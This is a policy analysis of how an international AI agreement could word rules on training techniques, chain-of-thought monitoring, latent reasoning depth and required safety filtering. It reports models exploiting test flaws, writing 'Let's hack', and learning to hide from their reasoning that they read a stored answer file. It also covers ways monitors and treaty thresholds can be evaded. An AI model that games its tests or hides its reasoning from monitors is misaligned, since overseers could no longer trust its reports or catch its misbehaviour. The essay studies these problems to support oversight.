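The check can also help detect restricted research. Scher and colleagues treat an unfamiliar method in a monitored run as evidence that somebody has been doing such research. Vague entries are more tolerable for this use, because an alarm only has to start an inquiry. A project might work out a new algorithm on a few hidden chips and then need a large, monitored data centre to exploit it. Small experiments could well be enough for the first stage. Scher and colleagues cite an analysis of the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that developers had needed less than the equivalent of eight H100 chips for about half of them. The whitelist would not prevent such research, but it would make the results harder to use at scale.

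### Trying the wording on three techniques

Suppose the parties list AdamW, the optimizer that the K2 Team used. At each step it adjusts the weights θ as follows:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\left(\frac{\hat{m}}{\sqrt{\hat{v}}+\epsilon} + \lambda\theta\right)$$

Here *m* is a running average of recent gradients, which indicate how the error changes with each weight, and *v* is a running average of their squares. The learning rate is η, λ shrinks the weights slightly, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Engineers choose how far back the two averages reach. If both use only the current step, the fraction becomes almost exactly plus or minus one, so the optimizer uses only each gradient's sign, not its size. Engineers know this as a different optimizer, with its own name. An entry that reads "AdamW" therefore covers at least one other algorithm unless it also fixes the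 permitted settings, and then it would need amending whenever somebody wanted a new value.

The same entry excludes Muon, a newer optimizer that treats each table of weights as a whole. Researchers at the Chinese company Moonshot reported in 2025 that it matched AdamW with about half the computation. The book version would restrict work on developing Muon because it improves efficiency. It is unclear whether the paper's version would, because halving the computation sounds dramatic but is less than an ordinary year's progress by the estimate that Scher and colleagues cite. If the technical body decided that the improvement wasn't dramatic, researchers could develop and publish Muon but couldn't use it in a run above 10²² FLOP until it was on the list.

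The book version restricts all "distributed or decentralized training methods". This covers a method that trains one model in several data centres and exchanges updates only occasionally, but on a literal reading it also covers nearly every large training run, because engineers distribute those over thousands of chips in a single building. The paper avoids this problem by using a different test, which is whether the method would enable the development of superintelligence outside monitored sites. To apply that test, an inspector would have to know how much computation a superintelligence needs, which nobody knows. A count of how often the sites exchange data would be a better basis for an entry. The draft already uses a similar number for hardware, treating separate machines as one cluster if the total connection between them exceeds 25 gigabits a second.

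The third technique is merging, which the K2 Team used to combine the specialised versions of its largest model. Merging changes a model's parameters, so it fits the definition of a method used to create frontier models. But it may not count as a training run, because Article II limits that term to processes that optimise parameters by "gradient-based or other search/learning methods", and merging by simple averaging involves no search or learning. The whitelist applies only to training runs, so a developer could complete a monitored run with listed techniques and merge models after the inspectors leave.

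Developers could also avoid the thresholds by merging models. A developer might fine-tune five copies of a model, each with slightly less than 10²² FLOP, and merge the results. Article II doesn't specify whether that counts as one run of nearly 5 × 10²² FLOP or as five small runs that nobody has to report. One added sentence would fix this, for instance by requiring developers to add up the computation used to produce every set of weights that ends up in the same model. Drafters can find gaps like this by testing their text on a published project before anyone signs it.

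### Who can change the rules

The technical body maintains and can modify the whitelist, but each member of the Executive Council, initially the United States and China, can veto its decisions. According to MIRI's *Summary*, most definitions and methods of implementation can be updated in this way, while fundamental changes need a formal amendment and the consent of the whole council. The parties would review the agreement every three years.

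If waiting would pose a security risk, the Director-General, who heads the technical body, can immediately change the FLOP thresholds, the size of chip cluster that counts, or the boundaries of restricted research. The change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it, and each member again has a veto.

Those emergency powers do not mention the whitelist. If a whitelisted technique turned out to be dangerous, the Director-General could declare research on it restricted, but it is unclear whether he could remove it from the whitelist that day. He could lower the FLOP threshold, but that would be a blunt response because it would apply to everyone. The omission may be an oversight, and it may do little harm, because either country's inspectors could refuse to approve runs that used the technique.

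The veto has opposite effects on the draft's two kinds of list. New techniques are not on the whitelist at first, so a deadlock keeps them out of medium-sized runs. But if the Director-General adds a new area of restricted research and one government refuses to confirm it, the restriction ends after 30 days and the research becomes legal again. A developer whose government intends to refuse could wait out the 30 days. For parties mainly worried that AI will advance too fast, a veto combined with rapid technical change is therefore much safer with an approved list than with a prohibited one. But a rival's power to freeze the whitelist indefinitely is a serious problem for a party more worried about falling behind.

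In the book version, no single state could do this. Its council has five permanent and ten elected members. If they don't reach consensus within 24 hours, a majority of those present and voting decides. The quorum is two-thirds, so six votes could be enough. In this respect it resembles the chemical weapons procedure. Scher and colleagues defend a small council as more responsive and flexible, and they doubt that powerful states would join on terms that didn't suit their interests. They are probably right about which terms powerful states would accept, but a council of two can act quickly only when both members agree.

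### A committee that decides what is banned

The technical body's Research Controls division would decide much of the list in practice. The division, which has a representative from each party, sorts restricted research into "controlled" work, which governments must monitor and make available for review, and "banned" work, which nobody may do. Parties must also not help others with banned research, and the draft's examples of help include funding, teaching and publishing. The draft provides no criteria for deciding which category a project belongs in. The division also interprets the categories and can modify them, subject to the same veto.

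Soon after the paper appeared, one reader summarized this part of it as a committee deciding what counts as research towards general AI and banning all of it. A member of the drafting team replied that they had no good answers yet about the details. The reader had no better proposal either, but offered some rough ideas, such as banning any system that still works well when other researchers copy it into a different field. That criterion would be easier to test than "materially advances toward ASI". It would have covered the transformer, which its inventors introduced for translating between languages and which now underlies most of the field.

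Vague boundaries are likely to discourage permitted research as well. Scher expects that criminal penalties would cut the effort spent on frontier AI research to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level, though he calls the figure speculative. People facing penalties avoid work that is close to what is banned, and they avoid more of it when the boundary is unclear. A researcher studying why models deceive their users may need to improve a training method, and would have to ask the division first. Scher also warns that well-meaning governments could implement restrictions badly and damage research that the agreement allows. Other critics argue that a research ban would slow AI safety work, which often requires experiments on capable models.

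Scher and colleagues don't deny these drawbacks, but reply that limits on computation will fail if algorithms keep improving, because building a dangerous model would take less and less hardware until governments had to monitor home computers. They add that progress sometimes jumps with little warning, and that an approach other than deep learning might need far fewer chips. The draft allows exemptions for safety evaluations and some other uses, and they hope the restrictions will do negligible damage outside AI. In a talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher acknowledged that benign and dangerous AI activities are hard to tell apart.

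Their main precedent for such a broad category is the American Atomic Energy Act of 1946. It restricted all data on making atomic weapons and producing fissile material from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, created it, unless a government commission decided that publication was safe. Lawyers call this the "born secret" doctrine. It works like an approved list for information. The Act covered new ideas before any official had heard of them, so the commission didn't have to foresee each discovery.

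The doctrine has weaknesses as a precedent for AI, some of which Scher and colleagues point out. Nobody knows whether it is constitutional, because the government dropped the one case that might have settled the question, a 1979 attempt to stop a magazine from explaining the hydrogen bomb. Congress had to loosen the rules in 1954 so that private companies could build nuclear power stations. The category was also tied to a physical product. Few people came across data on enriching uranium by accident, whereas a statistician with no interest in superintelligence may develop an improved optimizer. The American controls on encryption, which the paper also mentions, are a closer comparison, since encryption is a mathematical method with many ordinary uses. The government treated it as a munition until 1996 and then gave up most of that control.

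The closest precedent for a usable list is a voluntary one from the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists agreed not to carry out certain experiments with recombinant DNA, including cloning DNA from highly pathogenic organisms. A biologist could tell from the name of the organism whether an experiment was on the list. It is hard to think of a feature of a training run that would identify a listed technique as easily.

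### Proposals that don't name techniques

The main American proposals of late 2026 avoid the problem. *The strongest AI bills yet*, published by the news outlet Transformer in December, describes three in Congress, none of which has become law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model. A discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act would go further by putting government evaluators inside companies and letting the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.

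These are mostly outcome-based rules, which Scher and colleagues would also have preferred. They chose to target computation and techniques instead because nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. A rule that applies only at release would also let a company keep using a dangerous model internally. The evaluators proposed in the SAFE AI Act might notice trouble earlier, but most of that bill's measures would take 18 months to start.

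Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, proposed regulating timing in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). Among other measures, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Inspectors could apply this rule without understanding any training method, if they had the date the model was finished and a record of who used it for what. "Much stronger" and "help build" would be hard to define. If engineers use the new model to fix an ordinary software tool, and the training team uses that tool a week later, the model has arguably helped. Still, a definition of "help" seems easier to maintain than a list of algorithms, because it wouldn't go out of date with each better optimizer.

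OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman suggested at the end of November that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise them only after showing adequate safeguards. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), their proposed yardstick is perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p_i\right)$$

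For each of *N* tokens, *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one in ten would have a perplexity of 10, and a better model would have a lower one. Perplexity is a single number that applies to any language model, and a tester can compute it quickly without seeing the training code.

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. For example, a developer could make the model less confident in all its predictions during the test. If the model gave the right token a probability of one in four instead of one in two, perplexity would double from 2 to 4, though the model would still rank the same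 token first. A tester who could see all the probabilities would probably catch this trick by rescaling them, but a developer could also train a model to predict badly on the kind of text that testers use.

Kaplan also argued that a perplexity limit would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at programming without changing its perplexity, so a company at the limit would have good reason to use its spare computation that way. That might be unwelcome, since Scher and colleagues note that reasoning models in particular tend to exploit unintended solutions to their tasks. The limit would have led developers to prefer reinforcement learning without anyone having decided that it was safer.

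The parties could respond by adding a separate limit on computation for reinforcement learning. MIRI's draft does something similar by setting a lower limit for post-training, but it counts reinforcement learning as pretraining if a developer does it before adapting the model to particular tasks. A developer who moved reinforcement learning to that earlier stage would fall under a limit ten times as high.

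## Can a banned technique be worded precisely? The case of hidden reasoning

MIRI's draft treaty describes how a whitelist would work but names no techniques, so it has no wording to test. Safety researchers have discussed two possible prohibitions in much more detail, both meant to keep a model's reasoning readable. One would bar developers from training a model on the contents of its chain of thought. The other would bar them from building models that do long stretches of latent reasoning, which takes place in internal numbers instead of text.

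### Why readable reasoning matters

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) argues for protecting readable reasoning. A monitor, usually another AI model, can read the chain of thought and flag signs that a model intends to misbehave. For example, models have written "Let's hack" before exploiting a flaw in their tests. According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, monitors that read the reasoning can be far more effective than monitors that see only actions and outputs.

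Korbak and colleagues give two reasons why monitoring a model's chain of thought works. First, while a transformer produces one token, information moves only from earlier layers to later ones, and it can return to the early layers only as written text, so a long enough sequence of dependent steps must pass through the chain of thought. Second, models tend to write down thoughts even when they don't need to. Training can change this habit fairly easily, but the first constraint is part of the architecture. Monitoring is still incomplete, because some harmful acts need little reasoning and a harmless-looking chain of thought may leave out the part that matters.

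Developers may give up readable reasoning because text carries little information from one step to the next. Google's small model Gemma 3 1B chooses each token from 262,144 possibilities, so a token carries at most 18 bits. The model's internal state at each token has 1,152 numbers of 16 bits, or 18,432 bits. A model that passed its whole state to the next step could carry about a thousand times as much information, although nobody knows how much of that capacity would be useful.

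*Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Delaney, Guest and Araujo) uses the term "monitorability tax" for what developers give up to keep reasoning readable. The usual argument for an agreement is that, if this tax is substantial, a developer that accepts it alone may lose to competitors that don't, even if all of them would prefer that everyone accepted it.

The Frontier Model Forum, which represents leading AI companies, already recommends a mild version of both bans. Its brief *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) advises developers to "prefer not to train CoTs to 'look nice'" and to prefer architectures that need a written chain of thought for long reasoning. Both recommendations begin with "all else equal", and the brief adds that other considerations may override them. An agreement would need firmer wording, because an inspector could never show that a company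 had broken either recommendation.

### Drafting a ban on rewarding the reasoning

A natural first draft is "developers must not compute a reward from the chain of thought". Let *x* be the task, *c* the chain of thought, and *y* the final answer with any actions the model took. The reward *R* complies if changing the reasoning alone never changes it:

$$R(x, c, y) = R(x, c', y) \quad \text{for all } c, c'$$

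Inspectors could test directly whether the reward depends on the reasoning. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, a post by Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI control, suggests taking random transcripts, changing only the reasoning, and checking whether the reward changes. Two inspectors who ran that test on the same code should agree, which counts in the draft's favor.

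The draft's first problem is that it forbids length penalties. Long reasoning costs money, so developers often subtract a little reward for each token, which makes the reward depend on *c*. But a developer can get much the same effect by cutting the model off after a fixed number of tokens and giving no reward if it hasn't answered. The draft allows this because the reward depends only on the answer, yet the model still learns to be brief. It makes little sense to ban one method and allow the other. A reward based on length alone also can't favour one thought over another of equal length, so an exemption seems tolerable, though Korbak and colleagues warn that length penalties may lead a model to skip important steps.

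Rewards for staying in one language are harder to write a rule for. An early version of DeepSeek-R1 mixed languages in its reasoning. In 2025 its developers reported adding a reward equal to the share of words in the target language, which slightly reduced performance. This reward depends on what the model writes, but it makes the reasoning easier to monitor. Exempting the exact calculation, the share of words in a stated human language, would be safer than exempting rewards "for readability", because a developer could train the reasoning to look reassuring and call that readability. The chemical weapons schedules similarly exempt fonofos by its exact name.

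Fine-tuning on selected reasoning involves no reward at all. The DeepSeek team collected worked solutions from a model, filtered out those whose reasoning mixed languages or contained long paragraphs or blocks of code, and trained on the roughly 600,000 that remained. As the comparison of reinforcement learning with filtered fine-tuning showed, keeping some samples and discarding others amounts to a reward of one or zero. An entry that covers only rewards therefore has an obvious substitute. The drafters could close the gap with wording like this:

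> No score, filter or selection used in training may depend on the content of a chain of thought, except for its length and the share of its words in a stated human language.

This wording covers the filter for code blocks, but it also covers ordinary data preparation. Developers often choose a set of good examples to start reasoning training, and a company that removes transcripts containing private medical details is also selecting by content. The drafters could permit a declared set of starting examples and a few named filters, but each exception would need a definition and perhaps amendments.

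Another awkward case arises when a developer reads the reasoning, finds that the model is cheating, and repairs the faulty task before the next training run. Korbak and colleagues note that repeating this over several runs could favour models whose cheating doesn't show in their reasoning. The wording allows such repairs because they involve no score or filter. Forbidding them would be a mistake, because finding such faults is one of the main benefits of monitoring.

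### Pressure from rewarding outputs

A developer who follows the wording perfectly can still change what a model writes in its reasoning. With π again standing for the model's probabilities, the adjustment that simple reinforcement learning makes to the weights has two parts:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathbb{E}[R] = \mathbb{E}\left[R\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(c \mid x)\right] + \mathbb{E}\left[R\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x, c)\right]$$

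The term with *c* on the left of the bar adjusts the reasoning, and the other adjusts the answer given that reasoning. Even if *R* depends only on *y*, the reasoning term isn't zero, because training strengthens whatever reasoning came before a rewarded answer. This is how models learn to reason well. A literal ban on "training pressure on the chain of thought" would therefore ban reasoning models.

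The same term can put unwanted pressure on a model's reasoning. If training penalises the model for mentioning something in its answer, it also weakens reasoning that tends to lead to such answers. The answer term can have a similar effect, because the same weights usually produce both the reasoning and the answer.

*Optimizing the final output can obfuscate CoT*, a research note from 2025, measured this spillover in Qwen3-4B, a small open model. In one experiment, the model worked out from examples which objects would set off a detector, and the researchers penalised it for using the word "detector" in its final output. They never penalised the reasoning, but in some runs the word disappeared from the reasoning too.

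In another experiment, the researchers altered the stored answer to a puzzle so that the model couldn't solve it honestly and could succeed only by reading or changing the file that checked its work. When they penalised the phrase "ground truth" in its outputs, the phrase almost disappeared from its reasoning, with no loss of performance, but the model still used the stored answer. They then replaced the banned phrase with a judge, another AI model that scored whether the output mentioned reading the file. Although the judge never had access to the reasoning during training, the model came to discuss the file less in both its reasoning and its outputs. Its success rate was 11 percentage points lower than without the penalty. A longer run of 40,000 attempts instead of 10,000 raised the rate to 87 per cent, from an average of 82.6 in the shorter runs, so some of that loss may disappear with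 more training.

These are toy tasks with a small model, and the size of the effect could be quite different in a frontier model. However, the researchers said they hadn't had to try hard to produce it, and that the two phrase penalties were the first they tried. They also tested having one model write the reasoning and another write the output. This sometimes kept "detector" in the reasoning, but results varied widely between runs.

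Spillover seems hard to cover in an entry, because developers penalise outputs for rudeness, dangerous instructions and false claims, and few people would want an agreement to stop them. A rule could require separate models for reasoning and output, but on this evidence that would be expensive and the benefit uncertain. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) reports that a badly specified reward can also make reasoning harder to monitor, and the drafted wording would allow that too.

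So inspectors could probably agree on what the wording covers, except on data selection, but it allows several ordinary ways to get the result it is meant to prevent.

### Developers who broke the rule by accident

Some developers have broken a rule of this kind by accident. Redwood Research reports that Anthropic's April 2026 *Alignment Risk Update* for Claude Mythos Preview disclosed a technical error that had exposed the model's chain of thought to the reward function in about 8 per cent of training episodes. The error also affected two earlier models, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. A separate error had already exposed Opus 4.6's reasoning in under 0.01 per cent of samples, mostly near the end of training. Anthropic seems not to have decided whether it wanted to avoid such exposure for the older Opus 4.

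Redwood Research praised OpenAI at the time for apparently avoiding the problem. OpenAI then built a system to detect such training, scanned its past runs, and found that it had done the same thing. Some of its graders (models that score transcripts) had been able to see the reasoning. Redwood's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* reports that this affected 1.5 per cent of transcripts for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

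A strict ban would have counted all of these as violations, though it is unclear how much harm they did. OpenAI found that seeing the reasoning had no easily measured effect on the graders' scores, and that its measure of monitorability stayed fairly constant during the affected training. It repeated the training for a related model, GPT-5.4 Instant, and again found no effect on that measure. The Redwood reviewer mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis and said it removed about 80 per cent of the concern the news would otherwise have added.

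The remaining concern is rare statements. Suppose a model mentioned a dangerous goal in 0.1 per cent of the affected transcripts, and the grader marked down only those. That would be about 15 transcripts in every million, too few to change an average score. But frontier training runs are so large that these penalties might still teach the model not to mention the goal. To judge the risk, an outsider would need to know how much reinforcement learning OpenAI did, which the company treats as a commercial secret.

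A strict ban would need a way to handle accidents, such as a duty to report them and a threshold below which they don't count as breaches. The threshold would be hard to choose. Redwood thinks that inspecting 100 random samples would probably have revealed the 8 per cent error. The same check would have had at most about a 1 per cent chance of finding the smaller error, which came at a stage of training that may have influenced the model's behaviour more.

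The Redwood reviewer also warns against focusing too much on this technique. Spillover and fine-tuning on the outputs of earlier models could plausibly matter more than the small amount of accidental training. A developer could comply with the ban and still pass on hidden habits from a model trained before it took effect.

### Measuring latent reasoning

A ban on latent reasoning could name particular designs, but researchers have proposed many and will no doubt invent others. An entry covering the whole family would need to identify a feature the designs share. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, suggest using the number of sequential steps a model can compute without producing readable text along the way.

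Their definition comes from the theory of computation. A circuit breaks a calculation into simple operations called gates. Each gate either combines two numbers, for example by adding or multiplying them, or applies a function to one number. The depth of a circuit is the number of gates on its longest path. Many circuits can compute the same function *f*, so its depth is that of the shallowest one:

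$$\text{Depth}(f) = \min_{C \text{ computes } f}\; \max_{P \text{ in } C}\; \text{length}(P)$$

The size of circuit *C* may grow only polynomially with the number of the model's parameters. Without that condition, a huge table of stored answers would count as a shallow circuit for any function.

The next step is to mark some points in the calculation as readable, including the input and output tokens. For each readable point *u*, let *f*ᵘ be the function that produces it from the readable points before it. Then

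$$\text{opaque serial depth} = \max_{u \text{ readable}} \text{Depth}(f^{u})$$

A circuit can add *n* numbers in log₂ *n* steps, rounded up, by adding them in pairs, then adding the resulting sums in pairs, and so on.

Take a toy transformer with two layers, four internal numbers per token, and a text of *T* tokens. In each layer, the model first computes three sets of four numbers for each token, known as queries, keys and values. Each is a weighted sum of four numbers, which takes one multiplication and two rounds of addition, or 3 steps. Multiplying queries by keys to score how relevant each earlier token is takes another 3, and an exponential function takes 1. Averaging the values according to those scores takes 2 + log₂ *T*, and adding the result to the token's own numbers takes 1. A feed-forward network with four hidden units then takes 7 steps, plus 1 to add its result. The total for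 a layer is 18 + log₂ *T*, so two layers take 36 + 2 log₂ *T*. (This leaves out the final choice of a token.)

Now take a toy recurrent model, which carries a state *h* of four numbers from one token to the next:

$$h_t = \text{ReLU}(W h_{t-1} + U x_t)$$

Here *x* is the new token, *W* and *U* are tables of weights, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each token adds 5 steps (one multiplication, three rounds of addition and one ReLU), for a total of about 5*T*. The state never becomes text, so the whole path is opaque even if the model writes a word at every step.

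The last column of the table shows what happens if the toy transformer feeds its internal state back to its first layer at each step instead of writing a token.

| Tokens or steps | Toy transformer | Toy recurrent model | Toy transformer with latent reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 42 | about 40 | about 340 |
| 1,024 | 56 | about 5,100 | about 57,000 |
| 1,048,576 | 76 | about 5.2 million | about 80 million |

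The ordinary transformer and the recurrent model are about equally deep on a very short text, but their depths differ enormously on long texts, which makes the measure attractive for a rule.

The figures are upper bounds, because somebody might find a shallower circuit. For instance, if the toy recurrent model had no ReLU, a program could combine its steps in pairs, and the depth would grow with the logarithm of the length. Mamba, a recurrent design that some language models use, has a parallel form of this kind. An entry banning "recurrent architectures" would cover Mamba, but under a depth limit it would count as only moderately deeper than a transformer.

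Brown-Cohen and colleagues also wrote a program that computes a bound from a model's code in a few seconds. Its figures for the Gemma 3 models are about 28 per cent higher than careful calculations by hand. For Gemma 3 1B, the program gives 5,728 and the hand calculation gives 4,490. Redwood Research, which allows more powerful gates, gets 1,954. Because the result depends so heavily on the method of calculation, an agreement would have to specify which one to use.

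### Which steps count as readable

A model's depth depends on which points count as readable, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues say they have no formal test for readability. They suggest checking whether people can answer questions about the model's reasoning from the text or looking at what training optimised the text to do.

Sheffield, Westover and colleagues turned the second idea into a definition in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, first published by Redwood Research in September 2026. An output must meet three conditions to count as readable. First, the model must have learned to produce it by imitating material that people understand, which includes code and images as well as prose. Second, the developer must not have added new kinds of output, such as invented symbols or raw internal numbers. Third, the developer must not have retrained the model to use familiar tokens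 as a code for some other type of data. Sheffield and colleagues clarify that training must not send gradients back through the tokens as if they were ordinary internal numbers.

Redwood's guide applies the definition to designs that developers already use or have proposed:

| Design | What the model passes between steps | Depth |
|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | Text | One pass through the network |
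| Mamba | Text and a state that a program can also compute in parallel | Moderately more than one pass |
| Looped transformer | Internal numbers, as it repeats its layers *k* times before each token | *k* passes |
| Latent chain of thought | Internal numbers | One pass for each step of reasoning, added together |
| "Abstract" chain of thought | Invented tokens with no human meaning | One pass for each step of reasoning, added together |
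| Text diffusion using only tokens | Complete drafts that the model revises | One pass |

An inspector can apply all this before training starts, given the architecture, the training plan and the way the developer intends to run the model. Most outcome-based rules can't be applied that early. The drawback is that the measure doesn't depend on how the reasoning actually reads. A chain of thought still counts as readable if reinforcement learning gradually makes it unintelligible, or if the developer has trained it directly. Redwood also expects text diffusion to produce less legible reasoning than ordinary models, even though text diffusion has low depth.

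Redwood weakly rejects the obvious fix, which is to require the reasoning to stay in clear language. Developers would then have a reason to train the chain of thought to look like clean English, and it might no longer reflect the model's actual reasoning. An agreement that contained both this requirement and the ban on rewarding reasoning would push developers towards a practice it also prohibited.

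The third condition requires the most judgement. It is meant to stop a developer from disguising latent reasoning as language by translating internal numbers into text-like tokens and back again. Redwood thinks inspectors could apply it reliably, but concedes that new architectures would require a fair amount of human judgement. A simpler rule would count any step as readable if it passes on only a small number of bits. Inspectors could apply that rule more mechanically, but it would accept invented tokens that nobody can read.

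### Setting a limit

A limit on depth would be unusually easy to set. By Redwood's count, no open reasoning model has a depth above 17,000, and it would be surprising if any closed model had more than twice that. Even Gemma 3 1B would have a depth of nearly 2 million if it took 1,000 latent steps. A limit of 50,000, for example, would separate existing models from models that take that many latent steps, with room on both sides.

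Such a limit might also last for years. Among open models, depth has grown roughly as the fourth root of the number of active parameters. Redwood combines this with standard estimates of how developers scale up training and expects depth to grow by about 22 per cent a year. At that rate the deepest open model would take more than five years to reach 50,000. An entry naming an optimizer would probably need amending much sooner.

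Some harmless designs would use up part of the allowance. DeepSeek-V4-Pro repeats a small balancing calculation many times in each of its 61 layers, which adds 12,200 to its depth. Each calculation involves only 16 numbers and no learned weights, so it can't hide any reasoning worth worrying about. Redwood calls this a flaw in its definition. The parties could exempt the calculation by name, as they might with a filter for private data, but other cases would be less clear. Kimi-K3, another open model, is deeper than usual because it uses a recurrent form of attention, which Redwood considers somewhat concerning.

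Looped transformers are the harder problem because their depth can rise gradually. Running 60 layers twice gives about the same depth as 120 ordinary layers, which nobody proposes to ban. A developer could then move to three or four loops and stay under the limit. The number of loops may also change after training, so the entry would have to cover running the model as well as building it.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra may be an example, though the evidence is incomplete. According to its system card, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, Astra's chain of thought reveals less about its misbehaviour than earlier models' did. Some reporting suggests that Astra uses loops. According to Redwood Research, OpenAI's chief scientist said that the depth of its frontier models is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". Redwood thinks Astra could be two or three times as deep as the models just before it, but says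 it is unclear why its chain of thought reveals less. A depth limit of 50,000 would probably have been too high to prevent this if extra depth was the cause, and no depth limit would have helped if the cause was something else in training.

Experiments on smaller looped models may help settle this. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) tests the open Ouro models on eight tasks, varying the number of loops. Between four and eight loops, changes in monitorability did not correlate significantly with changes in how much the models wrote. An inspector therefore couldn't use the length of the written reasoning to judge how extra loops had affected monitorability.

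A depth limit also does little to constrain groups of models. Thousands of copies that exchanged internal numbers instead of messages could do a lot of hidden work together without a very long path through any one of them. Redwood suggests tracking the total computation in any group of models that communicate without readable text. A complete entry might need to specify both depth and total computation.

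### Banning the architecture or testing the model

Some safety researchers would rather regulate the outcome. Under one proposal from 2026, testers would train or prompt a model to carry out a hidden harmful task alongside its normal work, and the company could use the model internally only if a monitor caught it doing so. The monitor could use the chain of thought, the model's internal numbers, or anything else the company uses in practice.

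The test has advantages over a ban. Both bans matter mainly because they make sabotage easier to detect, and the test directly measures how easily it can be detected. It covers every substitute, including spillover and architectures that nobody has thought of. It also lets a company use latent reasoning if the company has learned to monitor it. People who think latent reasoning is safe can prove it instead of arguing about definitions. Outsiders can already run some tests of this general kind, because Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) released most of the datasets from OpenAI's own suite in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*.

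Critics object mainly to the timing. A company learns the result after it has spent heavily on the model, when its staff most want to use it. They would then argue about whether the testers had pushed the model too hard, or whether a last-minute improvement to the monitor was good enough. Redoing the training run would be extremely expensive, so the company would probably settle for a partial fix. With a depth limit, the argument happens before the money is spent.

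The critics also object that a test covers only the kinds of misbehaviour its designers thought of. People who read a chain of thought sometimes notice problems nobody was looking for, and a model could do well on the test even if its chain of thought no longer revealed such problems.

Supporters of testing reply that it is easier to remove a technique from the next model after clear evidence of harm than to ban it on suspicion. This argument depends on the evidence arriving quickly, and it might not. A latent architecture might at first be no harder to monitor than an ordinary one, then get worse faster with each generation. By the time tests showed this, companies might have built their tools, chips and staff around the new design.

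Between rival states, the argument about timing seems stronger still. A government could refuse to accept a bad test result for its leading company's model, and the agreement would have no court to decide whether the test was fair. A dispute about depth would at least concern a number that both sides could calculate from the same code. An agreement could also combine the two approaches by setting a generous depth limit and still requiring tests of the models that comply.

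A more modest first step is to require disclosure. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) asks companies to report the opaque serial depth of their advanced models, publish their policies on architectures that allow more latent reasoning, and let outside experts review the evidence on monitoring, perhaps every six months. The reports would cover internal prototypes at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier. To protect secrets, companies could give depth as a multiple of a known open model's, and outside evaluators could rely on staff interviews and a whistleblower channel instead of seeing the architecture. That might work within one country, but a rival government is unlikely to trust interviews with another state's engineers.

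*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) focuses on the results of monitoring. It treats successful monitoring as a chain of five conditions, any of which can fail. It asks developers to give outsiders access to chains of thought and to publish four indicators: how natural the reasoning is, how faithfully it reflects what the model did, how often monitors detect misbehaviour, and how much reading the reasoning helps them. The paper reports that none of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind publishes all four, but each has been reported by at least one frontier developer, so the request is practical. Disclosure would show whether depth predicts a loss of monitorability, which the parties would want to know before writing a limit into a treaty, though it wouldn't stop anyone from adopting latent reasoning.

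Both bans also have a limitation that better drafting can't fix. Korbak and colleagues warn that fewer tasks will require written reasoning as models become capable of more complex reasoning in their internal numbers, and better pretraining alone might cause this. Depth limits how many steps a model can take in sequence, but not how much it achieves in each one. A better-trained model might recognise a pattern where a weaker one had to work through the problem, even if the developer had never rewarded the reasoning or changed the architecture. An agreement could prevent this only by limiting pretraining. If a party relied on the bans alone, monitoring could become less effective even though inspectors always found full compliance. Testing the finished model would at least reveal the decline.

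## Rules that require a safety method

The two bans on hidden reasoning restrict how developers train models. An agreement could also require a safety method, such as removing dangerous material from the training data. An inspector would then look for evidence that the developer used the method, which is easier than showing that a developer never used a forbidden one. But a developer can use a required method without achieving its purpose, and a method that experts recommend when governments sign the agreement may look useless or even harmful a few years later.

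### Pass rates in China, examples in Europe

China already has a national standard for generative AI services that calls for filtering. The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), numbered GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025. The "T" marks it as a recommended standard, but it supports the official registration of AI services that can influence public opinion, so companies have good reason to follow it. Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek helped draft it.

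Under the main text, a provider must check a random sample of each data source, such as a website, before collecting from it. If more than 5 per cent of the content is "illegal and unhealthy", the provider may not use the source. The provider must repeat the check on the data it collects, then filter all of that data using methods such as keyword lists, classifiers (models that sort text into categories) and manual checks. When the model is finished, at least 90 per cent of its sampled outputs must contain none of the 31 listed risks.

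Those risks range from incitement to subvert state power to breaches of privacy. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translated a draft companion standard on training data. Its translation, *Cybersecurity Technology*, notes that "safety" in the standard includes censoring criticism of Communist Party rule. Other governments could adopt the checking procedure, but they could hardly adopt the list of risks.

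An appendix, which is for reference only, describes how to assess the filtering. Assessors manually check at least 4,000 randomly chosen items of each type of data, and 96 per cent must pass. They also run software over at least 10 per cent of the data, and 98 per cent must pass. The keyword list should have at least 10,000 entries and change at least weekly.

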